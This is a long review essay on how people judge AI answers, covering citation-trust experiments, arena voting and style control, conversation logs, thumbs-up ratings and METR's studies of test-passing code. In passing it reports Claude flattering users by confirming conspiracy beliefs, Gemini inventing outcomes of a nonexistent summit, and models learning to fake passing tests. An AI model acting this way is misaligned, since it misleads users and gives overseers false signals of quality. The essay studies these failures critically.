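Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that the quality of citations did matter. Each of their 303 participants wrote ten questions, which ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences. Depending on the participant's group, each answer had no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number in square brackets that showed a web address when the mouse hovered over it. For some participants, the addresses came from a web search on the answer. For others, they came from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.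 Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, which leaves a gain of only about 0.13 points over no citations. That gain could easily be chance, though Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. They compared random citations directly with no citations only for answers whose citations people had checked, and found no significant difference.

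People rarely checked the citations. They did so in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%, and checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see the address. Of the 197 people who received citations, 83 checked at least one.

This low rate makes the penalty for random citations puzzling, because people who never hover see the same bracketed numbers whether the citations are valid or random. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. For the tenth of answers that people checked to account for the whole penalty, trust in them would have to fall by nearly three points. People also didn't trust later answers less after uncovering a random citation.

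Most of the penalty must therefore have another cause, and chance seems most likely. Only 87 people received random citations, so a few harsh raters could have lowered the average noticeably. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes a difference between groups look more reliable than it is.

If the penalty is real, differences between the two experiments could explain why Li and Aral didn't find it. Ding and colleagues made every citation random, whereas Li and Aral broke only one link per answer. A web address about mortgages under an answer about the moon is also easy to recognise as wrong, while readers have to click a broken link to find out that it's broken. People who ask their own questions may also know more about the subject, or care more about the answer, than people assigned a topic to read about.

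Most participants in Li and Aral's study probably never found out whether the sources were real, so the result doesn't show that people don't care. Participants given links clicked only about one extra time for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each answer. Most of that extra attention went to the first few answers.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked citations trusted the answers less. This correlation doesn't establish that checking lowers trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. People are least likely to check the answers they find most convincing, so they are less likely to catch the errors in them.

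Five citations earned no more trust than one. Ding and colleagues suggest that one may be enough to reassure people. Evaluability could also explain the result, because each person saw the same number of citations on every answer. Those who saw five had nothing to compare them with, like the people who saw only one dictionary. Someone who saw both versions side by side might well prefer five, and preference votes from deployed chatbots are a better test of that.

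### Warnings and confident wording

Li and Aral's participants learned that green highlighting meant Google had found content similar to the statement, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. They saw both colours on some questions and only orange on others.

Li and Aral report that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but nobody in their experiment saw green (high-confidence) highlights alone. People saw either orange (low-confidence) highlights alone or both colors together. If they saw the two versions about equally often, the averages imply that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, while both colors together left it roughly unchanged. So it seems that warnings lowered trust and reassurance offset that effect, which is less surprising than what Li and Aral report.

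A drop in trust may also have been the right response. Li and Aral marked claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence online, so readers who trusted those claims less were using the warning as intended. Such warnings are useful if they reduce trust more for wrong claims than for right ones. Suppose that warnings reduce people's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 85%, and of wrong answers from 60% to 30%. Average trust would fall, but the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers would grow from 30 points to 55. A trust score for the whole answer can't detect this improvement.

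People with highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each answer than people without it. They may have used the colours as a cue in place of some of the reading. This would be fine as long as the colours were reliable, but they might not be if a company had reasons to make them green.

A confident tone, like a reassuring colour, can make people trust an answer more. In a study with 24 participants, researchers at Aalborg University found that people rated a chatbot's answers as more credible when it phrased them confidently, and more often chose it as their main source of information. Too much confidence put some participants off, especially when the chatbot couldn't support its claims, and others thought it more honest when it admitted uncertainty. A conversational manner also seems to raise trust in false information, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification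 tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University report on a trial that also tested verification tools.

### Length and fluency

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people could tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. With the model's usual explanations, they tended to overestimate its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

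The team also rewrote the explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer. People's estimates then came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and people got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. So tone can help people when it reflects how likely the answer is to be right, which a model's default tone apparently didn't do very well.

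Outside such experiments, length and fluency are hard to separate from content, because a longer answer normally contains more. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined how people evaluate answers that combine them. Six researchers at the University of Aveiro in Portugal put 23 prompts to four chatbots over three rounds. One collected the answers and removed the chatbots' names, three evaluated the answers, and two analysed the evaluations.

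Much in the answers could have misled the evaluators. The chatbots' answers to a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay ranged from 386 to 1,551 words. Gemini wrote the longest, and the team judged that its quality didn't match its length. The shortest, from LeChat, relied on rules for air travel. In the last round, the prompts asked about things that didn't exist, including an AI & Democracy Summit in Brussels in April 2025. Gemini said the summit had taken place and listed its outcomes. It cited credible documents on topics such a summit might have discussed, so checking that the references were genuine wouldn't have revealed the error. A reader would have had to notice that none of them mentioned the summit.

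Oliveira and colleagues report that the evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. This is what we would expect from attribute substitution, and it is notable because the evaluators were academics with assessment forms to guide them. But the evidence is weak. There were only three evaluators, all from the research team. The prompts and assessment forms also changed between rounds, so the new form, tiredness or harder material could explain any change in the evaluators' behaviour. Nobody varied fluency while holding the content constant, so the claim that fluency influenced the evaluators is the analysts' interpretation of the scores and comments. The study is more useful for its examples of plausible errors than for estimating how often people miss them.

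### Following advice without judging it

A user may also accept an answer without weighing any cue, because she expects chatbots to be right. If she does, making surface cues less misleading won't help her.

Shaw and Nave (2026) call this *cognitive surrender* in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where it is easy to come up with a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to give either right or wrong answers.

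In one study, 359 people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time, a difference of only about 13 percentage points. Their d′, which measures how well they told correct advice from faulty advice after accounting for their general tendency to follow advice, was about 0.6. The invented user whose answers someone had polished did better, with a difference of 25 points and a d′ of 1.1.

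With these rates, a person's own judgement adds very little compared with accepting everything. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, about 91% of the advice she follows will be right, and if it is right only half the time, 54% will be.

Compared with having no chatbot, access to an accurate one raised the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points, and access to a faulty one lowered it by 15. Some people would have got the same puzzles wrong without help, so the rate for faulty advice doesn't by itself show that the chatbot misled anyone, but this drop does. People who consulted the chatbot were also more confident, even after it had led them into an error.

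It is harder to show that they surrendered, meaning that they didn't think about the advice at all. Someone can work through an argument and be convinced because it contains the mistake they would have made themselves. The final answer is the same whether a person never checked the advice or checked it and missed the error, but the remedies differ. A user who never checks needs a reason or a prompt to do so, while a user who checks badly needs something easier to check. To separate the two, experimenters could record what people do before answering, or include some wrong answers that anyone who read them would reject. If people followed those almost as often as the other wrong answers, surrender would be the better explanation.

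Deference can also be sensible. Someone who has used a chatbot for months and rarely caught it in an error has good reason to expect another right answer, though the experimenters' secret instructions made that experience a poor guide. But if she is in the habit of not checking, she is less likely to notice if the chatbot becomes less reliable or if she asks it something it can't handle.

### Limits of the experiments

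Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measures of behaviour. In Li and Aral's experiment, each additional point of trust was associated with about one second less on the page and 0.1 more clicks. They take this as a sign that people who trust AI evaluate its answers less critically. But trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in either measure, so a person's trust rating barely predicts how carefully they read.

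Li and Aral also kept the text constant, so they can attribute differences to presentation but can't tell whether links made people worse at recognising errors. Shaw and Nave, and Steyvers and colleagues, can say more about this because they knew which answers were correct.

Participants had little at stake in their judgements. Li and Aral paid $2.40 for a task that took about 14 minutes, whatever ratings people gave, and Ding and colleagues paid $2 for about 17 minutes. A patient choosing between treatments has a much stronger reason to open a reference. Shaw and Nave tested whether higher stakes help by paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback. Performance improved, but faulty advice still made people less accurate. The stakes in a puzzle with a small payment are far lower than in a medical decision, but people who care more about an answer may still lack the knowledge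 to check it.

Experimenters who plant errors choose how often an answer is wrong and how obvious the mistake is, and both choices affect the results. Anyone who clicks a broken link will notice it, but even a careful reader can miss that a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Li and Aral also had to tell participants at the outset, for ethical reasons, that they might see fictitious information, and this probably made people more suspicious than usual.

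These experiments were too short to show how habits form. Surrogation, if it happens, takes longer than 15 minutes, and so does learning from a bad experience. A user who embarrasses herself at work by relying on an invented reference may check every reference for the next year, while another may accept references unchecked for years because the invented ones never caused her trouble.

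## Votes and conversation logs from deployed systems

Voting sites and chat logs record how people judge answers to their own questions, on a much larger scale than laboratory studies can. But features such as length are not randomly assigned, so people who vote for a longer answer may be choosing it for its extra content rather than its length.

### How an arena turns votes into rankings

An *arena* is a website where a user asks two AI models the same question. Their answers appear side by side without the models' names, and she votes for one, calls a tie or rejects both. Nobody tells her what to look for or checks whether the answer she picks is right.

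To rank the models, arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for scoring paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength, β, such that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a lead of about 0.4 in strength gives the stronger one a 60% chance of winning. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

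The same formula can include a term for style, such as length. If z is how much longer A's answer is than B's, then β_A − β_B becomes β_A − β_B + γz, and researchers estimate γ along with the strengths. They standardise z, so one unit is typically one standard deviation of the length differences in the data.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to votes on chatbots that search the web and estimated γ for length at 0.334. At that value, if two models are equally strong and one answer is a unit longer, the longer answer has about a 58% chance of winning. This advantage equals nearly 60 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale, slightly more than the 55 points that separated the top model from the sixth.

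Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, and A's answers are always one unit longer. A's apparent lead is 0.405 in log-odds, and the formula attributes 0.334 of that to length. With the remaining 0.071, A would win only 52% of contests between answers of equal length.

γ has to be estimated from other pairs, in which each model sometimes writes more than the other. If a model wins more often when it writes more, γ is positive. But response length doesn't vary at random. A response may be longer because it contains more useful information, and then γ includes the value of that information, so an adjusted ranking can penalise a model for being thorough.

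### Style control and the Llama 4 dispute

Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, began publishing style-adjusted rankings in August 2024 under the name *style control*. The adjustment covered length, headings, lists and bold text, and length mattered far more than the formatting. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked among much larger ones, fell in the adjusted rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 the arena made the adjusted ranking its default.

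These changes suggest that the small models ranked as high as they did partly because of how their answers looked, although the adjustment may also have removed some credit for content.

A dispute in April 2025 showed that a company could earn an arena score with a model it hadn't released. Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second. The score came from an unreleased "experimental chat version" whose answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. The arena published more than 2,000 of its contests so that people could read the answers. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and it changed its rules. Meta said that it regularly experiments with custom variants. When the downloadable version was later added to the rankings, it placed about 32nd.

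Tuning for voters is the obvious explanation for a gap of about thirty places between two versions of one model, though the versions may have differed in more than style. Style control adjusts for length and formatting but not for warmth, jokes or emojis. So a developer who tunes a model to win votes can still gain from any cue it leaves out, and the arena can adjust for a cue only after someone has noticed it.

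### Citations in Search Arena

Concern about citations in AI search is older than these arenas. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the answers of four early systems. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. The systems with worse citations tended to get higher ratings for fluency and usefulness. Four systems are too few to show a general pattern, and all four are now old, but the result raised the question of whether users reward citations that don't support the text.

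Miroyan and colleagues examined this with many more people. They ran Search Arena inside Chatbot Arena for seven weeks in the spring of 2025 and excluded unreleased models. About 11,650 people in 136 countries used it and cast 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or practical guidance, which may have no single correct answer.

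Voters tended to prefer the answer with more citations. The coefficient was 0.209, so an answer with one unit more citations had about a 55% chance of beating an equally strong rival. Ding and colleagues found no such advantage for five citations over one, perhaps because their participants, unlike arena voters, couldn't compare answers with different numbers of citations.

Citations had the largest effect for questions that asked for analysis, and no significant effect for those that asked for guidance, such as help with debugging. This may be because users can test debugging advice, but have little except how well supported an analysis looks to judge it by. Length mattered less than half as much for simple factual questions as it did overall.

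Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the quality of the citations mattered by taking about 800 conversations and retrieving over 20,000 of the cited web pages. An AI model split each answer into claims, paired each claim with its citation, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so one unit more of either kind gives an answer about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

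On these figures, an irrelevant citation increased users' preference for an answer almost as much as a supporting one did. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two, and that the mere presence of citations may influence them. This agrees with Li and Aral's experiment, where one bad link among several made no detectable difference to trust.

The evidence is weaker than the closeness of the two numbers suggests. The description of this analysis mentions adding the three citation counts but not length. A long answer has room for more citations of both kinds, so if voters like long answers for any reason, both coefficients will be positive. Miroyan and colleagues also found subtle cases among the citations labeled irrelevant, where the source covered a related topic or the claim went slightly beyond the source. A voter could miss those even after opening the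 page. Contradictions were probably rare, so 800 conversations may be too few to detect a penalty for them.

Search Arena did randomise one feature, the format of the citations, showing them either in a standard style or in the style of the company that made the model. The format made no significant difference to the votes, so voters don't seem sensitive to every visible detail of a citation.

Voters also respond to substance. Miroyan and colleagues entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena with and without web search, and turned off inline citations. Across 544 contests, neither version had a reliable overall lead, but voters preferred the version with search for factual questions. Since they couldn't see its citations, they probably preferred it for its better information.

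Win rates are a poor guide to accuracy. On 500 short factual questions with known answers, the version of GPT-4o mini that searches the web got 91.2% right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search got 90.6%. In Search Arena, GPT-4o mini won 29% of its contests and Gemini won 67%. Gemini may well have deserved its votes, since most users wanted more than a short fact, but someone who saw only the win rates might have guessed that it was more accurate.

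### When researchers vote

*SciArena*, an arena for questions about scientific literature, has collected more than 20,000 votes. For the first round of voting, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour's training. In each contest, they gave both models the same 30 extracts from papers and told both models to write plain text. They then had another AI model remove any remaining differences in formatting.

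Its voters seem to judge citations differently from Search Arena's. In the table, each coefficient is followed by the chance that an answer with one unit more of the feature beats an equally strong rival:

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
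| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), irrelevant and contradicting combined |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | combined with irrelevant |

When voting, the researchers rewarded answers for citations that supported the text and penalised them for citations that didn't, by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues estimated these two effects from 3,000 votes, again using an AI model to judge each citation. The number of citations hardly affected the votes.

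The votes also seem to be fairly consistent. When a second expert from a similar field judged the same pair of answers, they agreed 82% of the time, and experts who judged a pair again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time. This agreement means that the votes reflect more than passing moods, but it doesn't show that the experts were right, since they could share a taste for the same cues.

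### A second look at the researchers' votes

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's contests and concluded that researchers prefer fewer citations. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which its citations outnumbered its rival's. It rose by 1.8 points for each standard deviation of extra citation diversity, although that estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

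Diversity here is the Shannon entropy of the citations, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. An answer that cites eight papers once each has an entropy of 3 bits. Citing each of those papers twice raises the count to 16 citations but leaves the entropy at 3 bits. The negative effect of citation count applies when comparing answers of equal diversity, so it largely concerns answers that cite the same sources repeatedly. A citation to a new paper raises the count and usually the diversity too, so its net effect could be positive or negative. Summarizing the result as "fewer citations" could therefore mislead developers into making their systems cite fewer papers.

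The reanalysis also weakens the evidence that length itself wins votes. Zhao and colleagues' coefficient of 0.141 means that greater length raised the chance of winning by about 3.5 points between evenly matched answers. Hou and colleagues estimate a loss of 1.2 points, which they can't distinguish from zero, and their 95% confidence interval excludes any gain of more than 1 point. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they held constant how much each answer said that its rival didn't, using an automatic measure of overlap in meaning. This unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points per standard deviation. So the researchers who voted may have favoured longer answers mainly because those answers said more, which a length coefficient alone can't show. The analyses also differ in other ways, including which contests they cover, so unique content may not explain the whole change.

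Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset in which PhD students and graduates compared answers to research questions. Again, the judges favoured answers with fewer, more diverse citations. They also penalised mismatches between inline citations and the reference list by 10 points per standard deviation. But here length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21 points, even with unique content held constant.

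That last result is probably weak evidence about length. All 169 comparisons in this dataset were between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis has no separate term for which model wrote the answer. If one of them usually wrote longer and better answers, the analysis would attribute to length whatever else made those answers better. The reanalysed SciArena votes cover 23 models, which makes it possible to separate a model's quality from its wordiness.

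Companies often replace human voters with cheaper AI judges, so Hou and colleagues gave four of these judges the same pairs of answers. On SciArena's pairs, three judges favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points, while the researchers who voted had no reliable preference for length. The fourth, trained specifically to judge answers, had no length preference but penalised extra citations far more heavily than the researchers did. On ResearchQA's pairs, no judge significantly penalised mismatched reference lists.

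The judges couldn't open the sources, so they could assess only what was on the page. When Hou and colleagues scrambled the titles in an answer's reference list or put in wrong years, the judges' preference for that answer fell by 6 to 20 points. When they swapped the web addresses between references, so that each title led to the wrong paper, it fell by only 2 to 4 points.

### Expertise, task or method?

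SciArena's voters may have been less swayed by irrelevant citations than Search Arena's users because they could check them more easily, not because they were more diligent. They had read widely in their fields and might have recognised a paper that had nothing to do with the claim. SciArena's citations also show the authors and year in the text, so a specialist can sometimes spot a mistake without clicking. Search Arena's users asked about anything from market trends to health, and would often have had to open a web page to learn whether it was relevant.

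SciArena also gave both models the same extracts, so a citation that didn't fit was one of the few things that could distinguish their answers. In Search Arena each model did its own searching, and the answer with more citations may have come from the model that found more information. Voters could then have preferred it for that information, even if some of its citations didn't fit.

Some of the contrast must come from the methods. Coefficients on standardised features aren't directly comparable between datasets, because the size of a unit depends on how much the answers in each dataset vary. If answers in SciArena are more alike in length, as the common extracts and instructions might make them, then one unit there represents fewer words, and a voter with the same taste for length would produce a smaller coefficient. Zhao and colleagues interpret SciArena's length coefficient of 0.141,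 against 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena, as a sign of reduced length bias and more reliable votes, but it might only mean that SciArena's answers differ less in length.

Zhao and colleagues also combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones. If researchers strongly dislike contradictions and don't mind irrelevant sources, the combined coefficient would still be negative. The two teams used different AI models to label the citations, with different instructions, so one team may have labeled citations as irrelevant that the other would have labeled as supporting.

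Random voting in Search Arena is a less promising explanation. Experts who reviewed 100 of its contests agreed with the user 68% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Noisy votes normally shrink coefficients towards zero, so they could help hide a penalty for bad citations, but they can't explain why length and citation count had larger effects in Search Arena.

Labels and units don't seem to fully explain why the two groups of voters treated unsupporting citations so differently, so expertise and ease of checking probably contributed. The evidence for a difference in length bias is much weaker. A direct test would give both groups the same answers in the same citation format, on subjects where only one group has expertise. Without such a test, we can't say whether ordinary users would judge citations as well as the researchers if they could check them as easily.

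### What people check during a conversation

Votes show which answer people prefer, and conversation logs show more of what they did before choosing. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, published an *AI Fluency Index* in February based on 9,830 conversations on its website from one week in January. It looked for 11 behaviours it considers good practice, such as clarifying a goal or questioning Claude's reasoning. An AI model marked whether each one appeared in each conversation.

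About one conversation in eight produced an artifact, meaning something like an app, a document or a piece of code. In those conversations users gave more instructions and did less visible checking:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Providing examples | +13.4 points |
| Refining the work over several turns | +9.7 points |
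| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in identifying missing context. With 1,209 artifact conversations, the standard error of each difference is at most about 1.5 percentage points, whatever the underlying rates. The two smaller drops are closer to what chance could produce, though all three changes are in the same direction.

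The drops occurred even though artifact conversations involved more refinement, which was associated with more checking. Across the whole sample, users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, and four times as likely to identify missing context. Comparing conversations with the same amount of refinement would therefore probably show larger drops.

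Anthropic suggests that users may ask fewer questions about polished work because they treat it as complete. This explanation is the most relevant to Goodhart's law, since users would be judging the work by a surface cue. Anthropic also gives two others. Artifact conversations may involve tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a web page rather than preparing a legal analysis. Users may also check the work elsewhere, by running the code, trying the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

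It is especially plausible that users check code outside the chat. A programmer whose script crashes when he runs it will probably paste in the error message. Running the script tested it better than asking Claude to explain its reasoning would have, but the log may show only another round of refinement. A long report can't be tested this way, so a lack of questions in the chat would be more worrying. Separate figures for code and documents would help to distinguish the explanations, as would comparing polished and rough versions of the same work.

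The sample is also limited to conversations with several exchanges, so it excludes users who accept the first answer and stop, and they may be the ones who check least. Anthropic also thinks its users that week were probably early adopters who were already comfortable with AI. Its advice to question polished outputs is still sensible, but the logs don't establish that polish made anyone less careful.

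### What people reward with a thumbs-up

Thumbs-up ratings are closer than votes or logs to the approval that companies collect in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compares these ratings with a judgement of how the conversation might affect the user. The four researchers, two of whom were at Anthropic, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

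They first measured how common this was in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, where Claude might severely distort a user's view of reality, occurred in about 0.08% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development.

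The ratings come from a separate set of conversations on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations where it was moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues think this may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, though they add that people might have a lasting wish to defer.

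The transcripts make the first interpretation believable. When Claude may have distorted a user's view of reality, it was most often by enthusiastically agreeing with what the user already believed, including claims of being the target of a conspiracy. Claude rarely invented claims outright. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Unsurprisingly, they liked these replies, and a thumbs-up in such a case records how welcome the answer was.

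Differences in subject may skew the comparison with the baseline. The flagged conversations are disproportionately about personal matters, while much of Claude's ordinary work is programming. Programmers find out quickly when an answer fails, so they may give more thumbs-down. The flagged conversations could then have a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline even if users liked them no better than other personal conversations. To rule this out, we would need to compare the ratings of flagged and unflagged conversations on the same subject.

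Few users rate anything, and those who do may not resemble the rest. Sharma and colleagues warn that a rise in disempowerment potential over the year could reflect a change in who was leaving feedback. The same selection could affect the ratings if, for example, people attached to Claude are more likely both to confide in it and to leave a rating.

The classifier is another source of uncertainty. An AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and in validation it kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe sign. A stronger model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The thumbs-up comparison splits conversations between mild and moderate,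 so an error of one level there puts a conversation in the wrong group.

Most of these labels also describe what might happen to the user, since a transcript seldom shows whether a belief is false or whether the user would endorse a decision. But the team found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many later returned and said they regretted it. In about 50 other cases, people had come to believe things like elaborate conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement, and had often acted on those beliefs. Most of these people still held the beliefs, so asking them to rate the conversation again later would probably not have exposed the problem.

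## Field studies of finished work: code that passes tests and documents that look complete

A vote or a thumbs-up records what someone thought of an output soon after reading it, but the output's faults may only appear later, when a colleague has to maintain the code or act on the report. Studies of finished work come closer to measuring these later problems. Most of them concern software, because programmers keep detailed records of who changed what and who approved it.

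### What two passing tests leave out

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding assistant for a function that averages a product's star ratings. The assistant writes one that adds up the ratings and divides by how many there are. She tests that ratings of 2 and 4 give 3 and that a single rating of 5 gives 5, and both tests pass. Then she lists a new product, which has no ratings yet, so the function divides by zero and the page crashes.

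The tests were still worth running because they would have caught a function that returned the sum of the ratings or the highest one, which an assistant could have described as fluently as a correct function. But they would have missed a function that returned the median, or middle rating, because the median of 2 and 4 is also 3. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 would have caught it, since their average is 4 and their median is 5.

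If the assistant just makes the function return 0 for a product without ratings, the page stops crashing, but the new product appears to be the worst in the shop. The user could add a test for this case, but first she would have to decide what the page should show. Some interfaces therefore use tests to clarify what a user wants.

Tests can't easily show whether another programmer will understand the code next year, or whether it will withstand an attack nobody has thought of. A working demo has the same limits and usually covers fewer cases. A report with every expected section is slightly better evidence than fluent prose, since a reader would notice a missing section, but a model can fill a section without doing the analysis. A passing test is harder to fake than a complete-looking report, although models trained to pass evaluators' simple tests can learn to fake one.

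### Passing the tests and getting merged

Programmers who share a project propose each change as a *pull request*. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and either merges it into the code or asks for revisions. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared this kind of review with automated tests.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points) passed tests that the original programmers had written and the agent couldn't see. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged none of them ready to merge.

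Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other faults such as code that was hard to read. One of the four didn't implement the function properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks originally took, so the agent had probably done a good part of the work. But four attempts are very few, and the reviewers were METR staff, who didn't maintain the projects.

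In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can fix reported problems in software. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

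The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so their verdicts are noisy too. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 points lower when maintainers judged the changes.

The adjustment is exact only if maintainers never accept a bad change. Suppose they accept 34% of a model's changes. METR's method would estimate that 50% of the changes are good. If maintainers also accepted one bad change in ten, the true figure would be about 41%. METR also checked its result by counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

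Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed:

- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke something elsewhere in the project.
- The change didn't solve the reported problem, or had bugs.

Only the first is arguably a matter of taste. The others are failures of the kind that tests are supposed to catch.

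The comparison with people is unfair to the models in one respect, because the human changes had typically been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a year old.

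The results differed, with none of 15 in the first study and about half in the follow-up, but so did the tasks. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average in the first study and about 17 in the follow-up, where METR also told the maintainers to ignore whether a change came with tests. A user who asks for a small fix can therefore rely on passing tests more than one who asks for a large feature.

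Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests can be too strict to judge other valid solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Overly strict tests don't explain METR's result, because the maintainers rejected code that had passed. METR found one valid change that the tests had rejected among the 27 problems it checked, and correcting for such errors hardly changed the scores.

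Goodhart's law also predicts that tests should become less reliable as developers optimise for them. METR's evidence for this is weak. Scores from tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from maintainers, but with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. The share of passing changes that maintainers would merge is a better measure than the gap between the two scores, because the gap can widen even when tests remain just as reliable. If maintainers would always merge exactly half of all passing changes, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 70% would widen the gap from 20 points to 35.

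### Security and confidence

Ordinary tests rarely cover security. The best-known study of how users judge the security of code they write with AI is a laboratory experiment from the early days of coding assistants, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, some of whom had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. People with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

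Other experiments from the period didn't consistently find that assistants made code less secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C, and those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than about 10% higher than those without. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2024) studied 25 people and found that solutions written with access to GitHub's Copilot were more secure for a harder problem but no different in security for an easier one.

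All three experiments were small and used assistants that are now several generations old, so we can't use them to judge how secure today's AI-written code is. Perry and colleagues' finding about confidence matters more here, because a user who believes her code is secure has little reason to look for flaws.

### More code than software

If assistants help people write much more code that works, we might expect much more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for it in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone:

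| Activity | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
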